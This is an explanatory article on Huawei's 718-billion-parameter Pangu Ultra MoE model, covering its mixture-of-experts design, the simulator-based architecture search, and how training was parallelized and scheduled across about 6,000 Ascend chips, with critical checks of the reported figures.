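# Pangu Ultra MoE: Huawei's 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model

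## What Pangu Ultra MoE is and why it was hard to train

Pangu Ultra MoE is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Huawei. It has 718 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses about 39 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Huawei trained it on roughly 6,000 of its own Ascend neural processing units (NPUs). Tang, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made two central claims in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, a technical report that Huawei published in early May 2025. The first claim is that training reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup on about 4,000 NPUs. MFU is roughly the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. The second claim is that the model performs comparably to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the 2024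 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, Pangu Ultra MoE scored 81.3% and R1 79.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, R1 led by 84.0 to 83.5.

Huawei had little choice about the hardware. The US government put the company on its Entity List in 2019, which means American suppliers need a license to sell to it, and in October 2022 began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China as a whole. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, was the natural comparison in early 2025 because it was strong, open and very similar. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, but DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips. Getting about the same scores from a similar model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips would be decent evidence that those chips can train models of this size and kind.

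### One token's path through a layer

Pangu Ultra MoE has 61 layers and represents each token as a vector of 7,680 numbers. Huawei used a simulator to choose both figures. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through the same large feed-forward network. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces that network with a collection of small ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

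Suppose a token arrives at the feed-forward step of one of these layers. A small component called the router computes a score for each of 256 routed experts, picks the eight with the highest scores and sends the token to those eight. The token also goes through one shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router does. The layer then adds up the results. In the usual notation, with $x$ for the token's vector, $E_i$ for expert $i$ and $g_i$ for the weight that the router's score gives that expert:

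$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top 8}} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Each expert has an intermediate size of 2,048. If it has the three weight matrices standard for this type of network, it holds 3 × 7,680 × 2,048 parameters, or about 47 million. The 257 experts in one layer together hold about 12.1 billion parameters, but each token uses only nine of them, which hold about 425 million. A dense layer with 12.1 billion parameters would need about 29 times as much arithmetic per token.

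All 256 experts have to be loaded in memory, because each token will probably be routed to different experts from the last. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, perfectly even routing would send 128 tokens to every expert. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model's weights take up 1,436 GB, while the kind of Ascend NPU Huawei specifies for running the model has 64 GB. Training with an optimizer of the common Adam type, which keeps several high-precision numbers for each parameter, typically takes 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to about 11.5 TB, the entire memory of 180 such chips, before the model has processed any text.

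Tang and colleagues tested whether the experts come to do different things. They fed the trained model text from five datasets, covering web pages, general knowledge, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and programming, and counted which experts received the tokens in layers 3, 30 and 60. Even routing would give each expert 3.13% of the tokens. The actual shares varied widely between experts and between kinds of text, most of all in layer 60. The routed experts' combined output was about as large as the shared expert's in most layers, though smaller in the last. If it had been negligible, the layer would have amounted to a small dense one. Tang and colleagues also say that specialization improves the model's performance. That may well be right, but token counts cannot show it without a comparison model whose experts did not specialize.

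### Dividing the model among chips

The model's training state alone needs 180 chips, so the model has to be split across chips. Suppose a toy model has four layers, each with four experts, and runs on two chips, A and B. There are four basic ways to divide the work between them.

| Kind of parallelism | What A and B hold | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor (TP) | Half of every matrix each | Partial results, within every layer |
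| Pipeline (PP) | A has layers 1 and 2, B has layers 3 and 4 | Token vectors going forward from layer 2, gradients coming back |
| Expert (EP) | A has experts 1 and 2 of each layer, B has experts 3 and 4 | Tokens on their way to an expert, and the results |
| Data (DP) | A full copy of the model each, fed with different text | Gradients, once per training step |

(Gradients are the corrections to the parameters that training computes by working backward through the layers.)

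Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data constantly and quickly, so engineers normally keep it within one node, a server whose chips have fast links to each other. Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic, but B is idle until A finishes the first micro-batch, the small group of sequences that moves through the pipeline together, and A later waits for B. The share of time lost this way is called the pipeline bubble. Data parallelism is the simplest method, but in its basic form it saves no memory.

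Large training runs combine these kinds of parallelism. With eight chips, one could keep two copies of the toy model on four chips each (DP 2). Within a copy, one pair of chips takes layers 1 and 2 and the other pair takes layers 3 and 4 (PP 2), and the two chips in each pair split every matrix between them (TP 2). This uses 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 chips. Expert parallelism needs no extra chips. Instead of storing identical experts, a chip in the first copy keeps experts 1 and 2 while the matching chip in the second copy keeps experts 3 and 4, and the chips send each other tokens as needed. For the real model, Huawei used TP 8, PP 16 and EP 4.

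### Communication, memory and uneven load

Tang and colleagues report three bottlenecks in training MoE models on thousands of NPUs, all of which follow from the design above.

The first difficulty is communication between chips. When experts sit on different chips, every MoE layer has to send each token to its experts and return the results, and the gradients later travel the same route in reverse. The standard exchange is an All-to-All, in which each chip receives only the data addressed to it. A vector of 7,680 two-byte numbers is about 15 KB, so sending a token to eight experts takes roughly 123 KB per layer in each direction if none of them is on the token's own chip. This much traffic is a problem because links between nodes are much slower than links within a node, and the standard All-to-All treats both alike. Ascend chips make the problem worse. Tang and colleagues say the chips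 have a lot of computing power relative to their bandwidth, so they can easily finish their arithmetic and then sit idle waiting for data.

Besides the parameters, training must keep activations in memory. These are intermediate results from the forward pass, and they are stored until the backward pass has used them. In this model, the step that sorts tokens by expert takes up the most activation memory, as might be expected when each token goes to eight experts. The common remedy is recomputation, which discards activations and calculates them again when needed. Recomputing whole layers frees a lot of memory but repeats a lot of arithmetic, including steps whose results would have taken little memory to keep.

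The third bottleneck is uneven load. The basic routing rule doesn't stop the router from favoring a few experts. In extreme cases, known as routing collapse, the router sends nearly all tokens to those few and the rest learn almost nothing. Milder imbalance slows training. Suppose four chips should each process 1,000 tokens, but one holds popular experts and gets 1,500 of the 4,000. The other three finish early and wait, so the group does only two thirds of the work it could have done in that time. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective. But a strong penalty pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best, and in Huawei's small trials it made the model learn less well. A penalty also doesn't respond quickly when the load shifts from one moment to the next.

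### Measuring the waste

All three problems leave chips idle or busy with work that does not advance the training, and MFU puts a number on the total:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations the model needs per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second of one chip}}$$

An operation here is a single multiplication or addition of floating-point numbers (a FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, plus some for attention. A model with one billion active parameters therefore needs about six billion operations per token. If ten chips, each with a peak of 100 trillion operations per second, together process 50,000 tokens per second, they perform 300 trillion useful operations per second out of a possible 1,000 trillion, and the MFU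 is 30%.

The formula counts only active parameters, so for Pangu Ultra MoE it excludes the 679 billion that are not used for a given token. It also counts only the operations that the model needs, so arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory takes time without adding to the numerator. Tang and colleagues report a throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second alongside their 30.0%, so anyone who knows the chips' peak rate can check one figure against the other.

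### Later releases, and what Huawei left out

At the end of May 2025, Huawei released a second technical report, on the model's architecture and training methods. According to *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* (赵, 2025), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the report describes new ways of initializing and normalizing the network to keep training stable, a method for reinforcement learning on Huawei's larger CloudMatrix 384 systems, and further engineering that raised MFU from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about ten thousand chips. The article is promotional and gives no details of how Huawei measured the 41%.

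The weights came out on 15 October 2025 under the name openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1. The release notice on Huawei's developer site for Ascend, 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), lists a minimum of 32 NPUs with 64 GB each and gives the example of four servers with eight NPUs each. Together they have 2,048 GB, enough to hold the 1,436 GB of weights and leave some memory for running the model. Huawei also published a version with 8-bit weights, which take half the space. Users can choose whether the model reasons at length before it answers or replies directly. An account on the code-hosting site GitCode, openharmony-models, describes V1.1 as better at using tools than the earlier V1.0 and less prone to making things up.

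In July 2026 Huawei released a newer open model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, which is smaller than Pangu Ultra MoE, with about 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) reported that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, attributed the smaller size partly to a shortage of computing power, since much of Huawei's supply goes to other Chinese companies. The successor to openPangu-2.0-Pro, openPangu-2.1-Pro, became available on Huawei's cloud service on 15 November 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026).

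The first report on Pangu Ultra MoE omits the amount of training data, the length of the run and its cost. For the later openPangu-2.0-Pro, Huawei stated the amount of data, about 34 trillion tokens. At a steady throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second, each trillion tokens would take about eight days, or 1.1 million NPU-hours on 6,000 chips. 赵 mentions stable training on more than "18TB" of data, which is a unit of storage. At four bytes of text per token, a common rule of thumb, 18 TB would be around 4.5 trillion tokens and five weeks of training. If the writer meant 18 trillion tokens, training would take about 20 weeks. Neither estimate accounts for interruptions or for the faster setup that Huawei had by the end of May.

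The first report has no safety evaluation either. Tang and colleagues tested the model on 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, science, programming and medicine. None of them measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. The gap is most awkward in medicine, where they see strong potential for healthcare applications based on two sets of exam-style questions. Pangu Ultra MoE scored 87.1 on one of them, MedQA, against 85.8 for R1, but such a score is weak evidence of how often the model would give a patient harmful advice.

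## Choosing the model's design with small trials and a simulator

Training a model of about 700 billion parameters occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so Huawei could not train several full-size designs and keep the best one. Tang and colleagues instead trained models of about 20 billion parameters to find out how many experts a layer should have and how the router should treat them. To choose the number of layers and the hidden size (the length of the vector that represents a token), they used a simulator that predicts how fast a design would run on Ascend chips.

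### How many experts

The standard small model had 256 experts per layer and used about 1.6 billion parameters per token. Tang and colleagues compared it with versions that had 64, 128 and 512 experts but the same number of active parameters.

Many small experts are appealing because they give the router more combinations to choose from. If a layer has 64 experts and each token goes to two of them, the router can choose among 2,016 pairs. If each expert is split into four and each token goes to eight of the resulting 256, the arithmetic per token stays the same, but the router can choose among about 410 trillion combinations. It can therefore fit the processing much more closely to each token.

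In the trials, 256 experts gave a clearly lower training loss than 64 or 128. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Using 512 experts lowered it only marginally further, so Huawei settled on 256 as a compromise between quality and the overhead of handling more experts. Larger models may still benefit from going beyond 256. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a later model with 1.02 trillion parameters, has 384 routed experts per layer.

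Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared expert helps. One version sent each token to a shared expert and eight routed ones, and the other sent it to nine routed experts. The version with the shared expert had a slightly lower loss for about the same amount of computation. Tang and colleagues don't estimate how much the loss varies between repeated runs, so this is weak evidence.

### Penalizing uneven routing

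Huawei penalizes uneven routing with a load-balancing loss. For $N$ experts, $T$ tokens and $K$ experts per token, it is

$$\ell = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{N}{KT} \times (\text{tokens sent to expert } i), \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the router's score for expert $i$ on token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and its scores add up to 1. If the load is even, every $f_i$ is 1, every $p_i$ is 0.25, and the sum is 1. If expert 1 gets half the tokens and half the total score, and the others share the rest equally, the sum rises to 1.33. If expert 1 gets everything, the sum is 4. Training cannot adjust the counts $f_i$ directly, because they change in jumps, but it can adjust the scores. An expert with a high count adds more to the penalty per unit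 of score, so training pushes its score down hardest.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which tokens are counted together. If it applies to each sequence separately, it makes the model spread the tokens of pure Python code over all the experts, including those best at poetry. Counting over many sequences lets the code in one balance the poetry in another, but the load can then be even overall and still very uneven at a given moment.

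Tang and colleagues compared four scopes: one sequence, one micro-batch, the expert-parallel group (the chips that split a set of experts among them), and the larger data-parallel group. With the full model's settings, an expert-parallel group would cover eight sequences and the data-parallel group roughly 94. The widest scope tended to give the lowest training loss. With a weak penalty, $\alpha$ = 0.0001, the expert-parallel group did almost exactly as well. A strong penalty of 0.01 kept the load much more even but made the main loss worse.

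Huawei chose the expert-parallel group because the wider scope requires more chips to exchange their counts, which might slow training. Tang and colleagues published no timings for this. The counts are only 256 numbers per layer, so any slowdown would probably come from chips waiting for each other rather than from the amount of data. The choice also makes sense because chips in the same expert-parallel group process each other's tokens, so uneven load within that group directly slows training.

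DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the router adds a bias to each expert's score before picking the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a fixed amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. The only penalty is a weak one, applied to each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance. DeepSeek reports better results with this approach than with penalties alone. Huawei's published trials compare penalties only with other penalties, so they don't show whether its method is better or worse than DeepSeek's.

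### Dropping tokens or keeping them all

Even with a penalty, some experts receive more tokens than others. To limit this, Huawei tested capping the number of tokens per expert at 1.5 times the even share. In the earlier example of 4,096 tokens, with an even share of 128, the cap is 192. If the router sends 250 tokens to one expert, 58 of them skip it. Experts with fewer than 192 tokens get padding, so every expert does a computation of the same size and no chip waits long for another.

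Dropping tokens speeds up training but makes the model worse. With 64 experts, the 20B model that dropped tokens had a loss about 0.008 higher than the one that kept them all. With 256 experts the gap was about 0.017, which means the model that dropped tokens gave the correct next token a probability about 1.7% lower, on (geometric) average, than the other model did.

The share of dropped tokens also rose with model size, from about 6% in the 20B model to about 8% in a 718B model with the same cap. Both had 256 experts, so the number of experts cannot explain the increase. Tang and colleagues conclude that dropping tokens would hurt the larger model more. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only two model sizes, and they report no loss comparison at 718B. Huawei decided to keep every token and even out the load by moving experts between chips.

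### What the simulator does

Huawei had mostly settled the expert structure and was aiming for about 700 billion parameters, but it still had to choose the depth, width, exact number of experts and other dimensions. Tang and colleagues narrowed the possibilities to roughly 10,000 configurations.

For each candidate model, the simulator takes a description of the model, a way of dividing it among chips, and the hardware's specifications. These include the Ascend 910B's peak arithmetic rate, its memory, the bandwidth and latency of its connections, and how efficiently it runs different operations. The simulator breaks a pass through the model into individual matrix multiplications, memory accesses and exchanges between chips, and estimates how long each takes. It also accounts for operations that can run at the same time. A 20-millisecond multiplication and a 15-millisecond exchange take 35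 milliseconds one after the other, but could take as little as 20 if they overlap. The simulator then calculates the time per batch, and from that the throughput and the MFU. Huawei repeated this for different ways of dividing each model, and for both training and inference (running the finished model).

Tang and colleagues checked the simulator against two real training setups:

| Setup | Simulated time for one forward and backward pass | Measured time | Simulated time too short by |
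|---|---|---|---|
| Small test model, 128 NPUs | 3.03 s | 3.40 s | 11% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, about 6,000 NPUs | 15.49 s | 17.20 s | 10% |

The simulated times are too short because the simulator assumes perfectly even division of work, ideal overlap and efficient memory access. Tang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for choosing a design, since the error inflates every candidate's throughput by a similar amount.

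The argument works only if the simulator's errors are similar across designs. Suppose the simulator shows design A running 8% faster than design B. If it underestimates the real time by 10% for both, A is still 8% faster. If it underestimates by 15% for A and 5% for B, B is about 3% faster.

Only the first of the two checks, on the small test model, could have guided Huawei's choice, because Huawei ran the second after training Pangu Ultra MoE. The test model was a poor stand-in for the final one. It had six layers and four experts per layer, each with an intermediate size of 49,152, against 2,048 in the final model. Each number sent to an expert therefore went through 24 times as much arithmetic, which makes communication, the main difficulty with MoE models, look small relative to computation. The test model also used a different form of attention and no pipeline parallelism. Still, the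 two checks gave similar errors for very different models, which is somewhat reassuring.

The size Tang and colleagues give for it, 4.2 billion parameters, also conflicts with the dimensions they list, which imply 33 to 47 billion, depending on whether each expert has two or three weight matrices. A misplaced decimal point (4.2 for 42) would explain the discrepancy.

Both checks measured training. Tang and colleagues also used simulated inference speeds to choose the design, but they report no check of those speeds.

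### The eight finalists

The search produced eight leading designs. All use multi-head latent attention (MLA) with 128 heads. MLA, which DeepSeek developed, compresses the stored keys and values. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and sends each token to eight routed experts, and every expert has an intermediate size of 2,048. The parameter counts below are estimates that assume the first three layers are dense and the attention dimensions match DeepSeek-V3's.

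| Design | Layers | Hidden size | Routed experts | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 7,168 | 256 | 670B |
| 2 | 62 | 7,168 | 256 | 680B |
| 3 | 66 | 7,168 | 240 | 680B |
| 4 | 70 | 6,144 | 256 | 660B |
| 5 | 70 | 7,168 | 240 | 730B |
| 6 | 70 | 7,168 | 256 | 770B |
| 7 | 61 | 7,680 | 256 | 720B |
| 8 | 66 | 7,680 | 256 | 780B |

Design 7 became Pangu Ultra MoE. Tang and colleagues explain its speed by how well its dimensions fit the hardware:

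- **Matrix shapes.** The matrix unit of an Ascend chip multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. If every dimension is a multiple of 256, the matrices still divide into whole blocks after Huawei splits them among chips. The hidden size of 7,680 is 30 × 256.
- **Number of experts.** 256 is a power of two, so the experts divide evenly among groups of 32 chips, with eight on each.
- **Number of layers.** Huawei's pipeline has 64 places for layers. The 61 ordinary layers take 61 of them, the extra layer for multi-token prediction (MTP) takes one, and the output calculations take the space of two.

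These are sensible reasons for choosing such numbers, but they don't explain why design 7 beat design 1, which has the same number of layers and experts. Design 1's hidden size of 7,168 is also a multiple of 256, as is every other hidden size in the table. The number of experts also doesn't need to be a power of two to divide evenly among 32 chips. Any multiple of 32 works, including the 384 experts of *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, but 240 experts would mean seven and a half per chip.

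Tang and colleagues say that a larger hidden size suits Ascend chips because the chips have a lot of computing power relative to their bandwidth. This argument is weaker for the experts, because their intermediate size is fixed at 2,048. Making the hidden size 7% larger means sending 7% more data and doing 7% more arithmetic, so the ratio of arithmetic to data doesn't change. Wider matrices could still help by spreading fixed delays over more work.

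Tang and colleagues compare the finalists by "normalized throughput" but don't define the term. They say that a smaller hidden size reduces performance by around 4% to 25%, and cite design 1 against design 7 as one example. Design 7 does about 5% more arithmetic per token, judging by its 39 billion active parameters against 37 billion for a model of design 1's dimensions. If throughput means tokens per second, design 7 would have to use the chips almost 10% more efficiently to have a 4% lead. If Huawei adjusted throughput for the arithmetic per token, design 7 could have a 4% lead and still process about 1% fewer tokens per second than design 1.

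The same problem affects the comparison with design 8, which has five more layers than design 7 and is otherwise identical. Design 7 had nearly 15% higher training throughput, but a model with 61 layers should process about 8% more tokens per second than one with 66 simply because it does less work. A better fit to the hardware would therefore explain a gain of only about 6%. The simulator's errors probably wouldn't erase a 15% lead, since the finalists are fairly similar to one another, but they might erase a lead of 4%.

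The search ranked speed and not quality. Huawei did not train the finalists to see which learned best, and their estimated sizes range from 660 to 780 billion parameters. Quality came in earlier, through the 20B trials, the target size and a formula for the best width at a given depth, which Tang and colleagues take from studies published in 2020:

$$\log(d_{\text{hidden}}) = 5.039 + 0.0555\,L$$

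With natural logarithms and $L$ = 61 layers, the formula gives a hidden size of about 4,560. The upper end of its stated uncertainty is about 5,080, still far below the 7,680 Huawei chose. With base-10 logarithms, the result would be in the hundreds of millions. For a hidden size of 7,680, the formula gives about 70 layers. Huawei must therefore have searched well outside the formula's range, so the formula can't justify the chosen shape. Searching there may still have been right, as DeepSeek-V3 is also much wider than the formula suggests.

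### Comparison with DeepSeek-V3

Design 1 has the same number of layers, hidden size and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei's final choice differs from it mainly in width:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Hidden size | 7,168 | 7,680 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Routed experts per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Expert intermediate size | 2,048 | 2,048 |
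| Attention | MLA, 128 heads | MLA, 128 heads |
| Load balancing | Adjustable bias, weak penalty per sequence | Penalty per expert-parallel group, moving experts |
| Total parameters | 671B | 718B |
| Active parameters | 37B | 39B |

The width alone accounts for the difference in size. Nearly all the weight matrices have the hidden size as one of their dimensions, so the total grows almost in proportion to it:

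$$671\text{B} \times \frac{7{,}680}{7{,}168} \approx 719\text{B}$$

The search through 10,000 configurations probably didn't arrive so close to DeepSeek-V3 by chance. All eight finalists share DeepSeek-V3's expert size, attention heads and number of active experts, which suggests that Huawei started from DeepSeek's design and adjusted it for Ascend. The search is therefore better evidence for a modest adjustment than for a new architecture. Adapting a published design is ordinary practice, and is separate from the later allegation about DeepSeek's trained weights.

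### What the successor kept and changed

Huawei kept MLA in openPangu-2.0-Pro, the smaller successor from July 2026, but changed much else. The model activates 3.6% of its parameters per token, compared with 5.4% for Pangu Ultra MoE. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) describes the other changes. Two thirds of the attention layers use only nearby text, while the rest select relevant tokens from the whole text, which reduces the computing resources needed to handle up to 512,000 tokens at once. The MTP module predicts three extra tokens to speed up generation. Huawei also replaced the usual connection that carries information past each layer with four parallel streams, and trained the model with Muon, an optimizer meant to help it learn faster from the same data.

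According to 智东西, Huawei published no comparison with other companies' models and acknowledged that its own clearly trailed the best ones on complex, real-world software engineering. Huawei released the training code on 28 September 2026, as 李 reported in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (2026). Its cloud service withdrew the hosted version on 30 November in favor of openPangu-2.1-Pro, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026).

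At Huawei's developer conference in June, Yu Chengdong said that, besides the shortage of computing power, the model was smaller because AI computing is very expensive and Huawei was concentrating on latency and throughput, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026). With 18 billion active parameters instead of 39 billion, openPangu-2.0-Pro needs less than half as much arithmetic per token, not counting the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

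## Spreading the training over 6,000 chips

Huawei used the same simulator to choose the model's shape and to decide how to divide the model among chips for the real run. One copy of the model takes up 8 × 16 = 128 NPUs. Four copies share each layer's experts, so the number of copies must be a multiple of four. *Pangu Ultra MoE* gives the total number of chips only as "6K", but 48 copies would use 6,144.

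| Setting | Value | What it does | Cost of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism (TP) | 8 | Splits the attention matrices among eight chips | Constant exchanges over slow links between nodes |
| Pipeline parallelism (PP) | 16 | Leaves each chip with about four layers | More waiting while the pipeline fills and empties |
| Virtual stages per chip | 2 | Roughly halves that waiting | More traffic between stages |
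| Expert parallelism (EP) | 4 | Spreads each layer's experts over four nodes | More traffic between nodes, less even load |
| Micro-batch size | 2 sequences | Evens out the load on the experts | More activation memory, fewer micro-batches |

Huawei chose TP 8 because of the hardware's layout. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on an earlier dense model with 135 billion parameters, describes nodes of eight NPUs, all directly linked, with 200-gigabit-per-second connections between nodes. If the MoE run used the same kind of node, a TP group of eight fills exactly one. A group of 16 would span two nodes, and its chips would sit idle several times per layer while partial results crossed the slower links. Huawei also splits each matrix multiplication into four tiles, so that a chip can send the result of one tile while it computes the next. This cut the time chips spent waiting for these exchanges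 to about a quarter.

### Keeping experts whole

Tensor parallelism suits the large attention matrices but not the experts, whose intermediate size is only 2,048. Splitting each expert across eight chips would leave slices 256 wide, so each chip would hold slices of 64 experts instead of eight whole ones. Each chip would use the same memory and do the same amount of arithmetic, but in many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones. Each number it loaded from a token's vector would take part in 256 multiplications per matrix instead of 2,048. The chip would get through the arithmetic slowly because it would spend its time loading data.

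Huawei instead spreads whole experts across the eight chips of a node. Combined with EP 4, this gives 8 × 4 = 32 groups of experts, one per chip, each with eight of a layer's 256 experts. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute later made the same choice on newer Ascend chips for further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026).

EP 4 is a compromise between memory use, communication and load balance. EP 8 would save memory, because each chip would hold four experts per layer instead of eight. But tokens would have to travel among eight nodes, and a group of four experts is more likely than a group of eight to receive unusually many tokens.

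### Keeping the pipeline full

With 16 stages, filling and emptying the pipeline can waste a lot of time. For $p$ stages and $n$ micro-batches, *Pangu Ultra* gives the share of time lost as

$$\text{bubble} = \frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) reduced this loss by giving each chip several short stretches of the model, called virtual stages, instead of one long one. With two virtual stages per chip, a chip at the start of Huawei's pipeline holds layers 1, 2, 33 and 34 instead of layers 1 to 4. The first micro-batch then reaches the last chip after 15 stretches of two layers instead of four, so the chips wait half as long. But every micro-batch travels through the pipeline twice, which doubles the traffic between stages.

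Tang and colleagues report a bubble of 18.98% for a plain pipeline and 10.49% with two virtual stages. They don't give the number of micro-batches, but 64 fits both figures:

$$\frac{15}{64+15} \approx 19.0\% \qquad\qquad \frac{15}{2 \times 64+15} \approx 10.5\%$$

The reported throughput supports this inference. With 48 copies of the model, each processing 64 micro-batches of two sequences, a training step covers 6,144 sequences. If each sequence has 4,096 tokens, as in most of the dense model's training, a step covers 25.2 million tokens. At the measured 17.20 seconds per forward and backward pass, that is 1.46 million tokens per second, which matches the reported figure.

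The two bubble figures match the formula so closely that Huawei probably calculated them rather than measured them. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long and that data moves between them instantly, so the real idle time was probably higher.

The bubble also grows with micro-batch size. For the same 6,144 sequences, it would be 5.5% with micro-batches of one sequence and 19% with micro-batches of four. Huawei accepted a bubble between these two to get a more even load, since differences between texts average out when the experts process more tokens at once.

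More virtual stages per chip would have reduced the bubble too. The dense model had six. With four, Pangu Ultra MoE would have had a bubble of 5.5%, but each virtual stage would have held only one layer, and the end of the model doesn't divide neatly into pieces of that size.

That end consists of the MTP layer, the output head (which turns the final vectors into predictions) and the loss calculation. Together they take about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary MoE layer, while each virtual stage has room for two layers. If Huawei had put them all in one stage, it would have taken 25% longer than the others. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the chips running the other stages would have been idle at regular intervals.

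Huawei split this work between the last two stages. The second-to-last stage has one ordinary layer and the MTP layer, which takes 1.05 times as long as an ordinary layer. This is now the heaviest stage, taking as long as 2.05 ordinary layers. The last stage has only the output head and the loss calculation, which together take as long as 1.5 layers. The extra 0.05 in the heaviest stage is 5% of a layer but only 2.5% of the stage, though Tang and colleagues call it a 5% overflow.

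### Sending tokens to experts in two steps

A poor method of sending tokens to their experts would leave chips idle in every MoE layer, saturating the links between nodes while barely using the fast links within them.

Tang and colleagues compare the amount of data for three methods. In the table below, one unit is the token vectors of one sequence.

| Method | Between nodes | Within nodes |
|---|---|---|
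| AllGather: every token goes to all 32 chips | 32 | – |
| All-to-All: one copy goes to each chosen expert | 8 | – |
| Huawei's two-step method | 3 | 8 |

In Huawei's first step, chips in the same position in the four nodes exchange all their tokens. Chip 1 of node A, for example, sends its tokens to chip 1 of nodes B, C and D. This AllGather involves only four chips and sends three copies of each token over the slow links. Each node then has every token and selects the ones routed to its own experts. In the second step, an All-to-All within the node sends these tokens to the chips that hold those experts.

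The total volume rises from 8 units to 11 by Tang and colleagues' own figures, although they say it falls. But traffic on the slow links does fall, and that matters more. Even if the two steps ran one after the other, the method would save time as long as links within a node were more than 1.6 times as fast as links between nodes. On DeepSeek's Nvidia cluster, they were about 3.2 times as fast.

The comparison slightly overstates the slow traffic of the plain All-to-All, because it counts all eight copies as leaving the node. With even routing, two of a token's eight experts are on its own node, so about six copies leave. On that count, Huawei's method halves the slow traffic, and it saves time only if the fast links are at least twice as fast as the slow ones.

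Sending every token to every node wastes little when there are only four nodes. If routing is even, the chance that a given node has none of a token's eight experts is about 10%. With eight nodes it would be 34%, and each token would need seven extra copies. DeepSeek-V3's experts span eight nodes, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the router can send a token to at most four of them. Huawei's method puts no such limit on the router, but it becomes less attractive as EP grows.

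Tang and colleagues don't report how much the method gained by itself. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes models that China Telecom trained on Ascend chips, reports that a similar method raised throughput by about 15% over a plain All-to-All with EP 16. Huawei employees co-wrote that report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Hiding communication behind computation

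Even with a faster exchange, chips have to wait for tokens to arrive before their experts can process them. They can do little else in the same micro-batch, because nearly every step needs the result of the one before. A different micro-batch doesn't depend on those results, so Huawei pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. For example, while the tokens of micro-batch 20 are being sent to their experts, a chip can calculate gradients for micro-batch 5. When those gradients have to be sent, it returns to micro-batch 20.

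The slow exchanges between nodes run during the long computations (attention and the routed experts), and the faster exchanges within a node run during the short ones (the router and the shared expert). The two kinds of exchange use different links, so they can also run simultaneously.

Two further changes fill smaller gaps:

- **Postponing weight gradients.** For each expert, the backward pass calculates gradients for the inputs and gradients for the weights. The preceding layer needs the first kind immediately, but nothing in the backward pass depends on the second. Huawei calculates the weight gradients at moments when the chip would otherwise wait for data.
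- **Giving the CPU time to catch up.** The server's ordinary processor issues the NPU's instructions. Before an All-to-All, it has to find out how many tokens will go to each chip, and the NPU can run out of work in the meantime. Huawei moves a large matrix multiplication into this gap. The team behind *SLAI T-Rex* fills a similar gap with the shared expert, which doesn't depend on the router's choices.

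Tang and colleagues report that 95% of the communication for tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism overlaps with computation. They don't break the figure down by type or explain how they measured it. Liu and colleagues attribute a training performance gain of about 10% to the combination of virtual stages and this kind of pairing.

### The contrast with DualPipe

DeepSeek had already paired forward and backward passes in a schedule called DualPipe, because communication took about as long as computation in DeepSeek-V3's training. DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. The first chip handles the first stage for micro-batches going one way and the last stage for those going the other, so it can pair a forward pass from one direction with a backward pass from the other. But the chip needs the parameters of both stages, so the pipeline holds two copies of the model.

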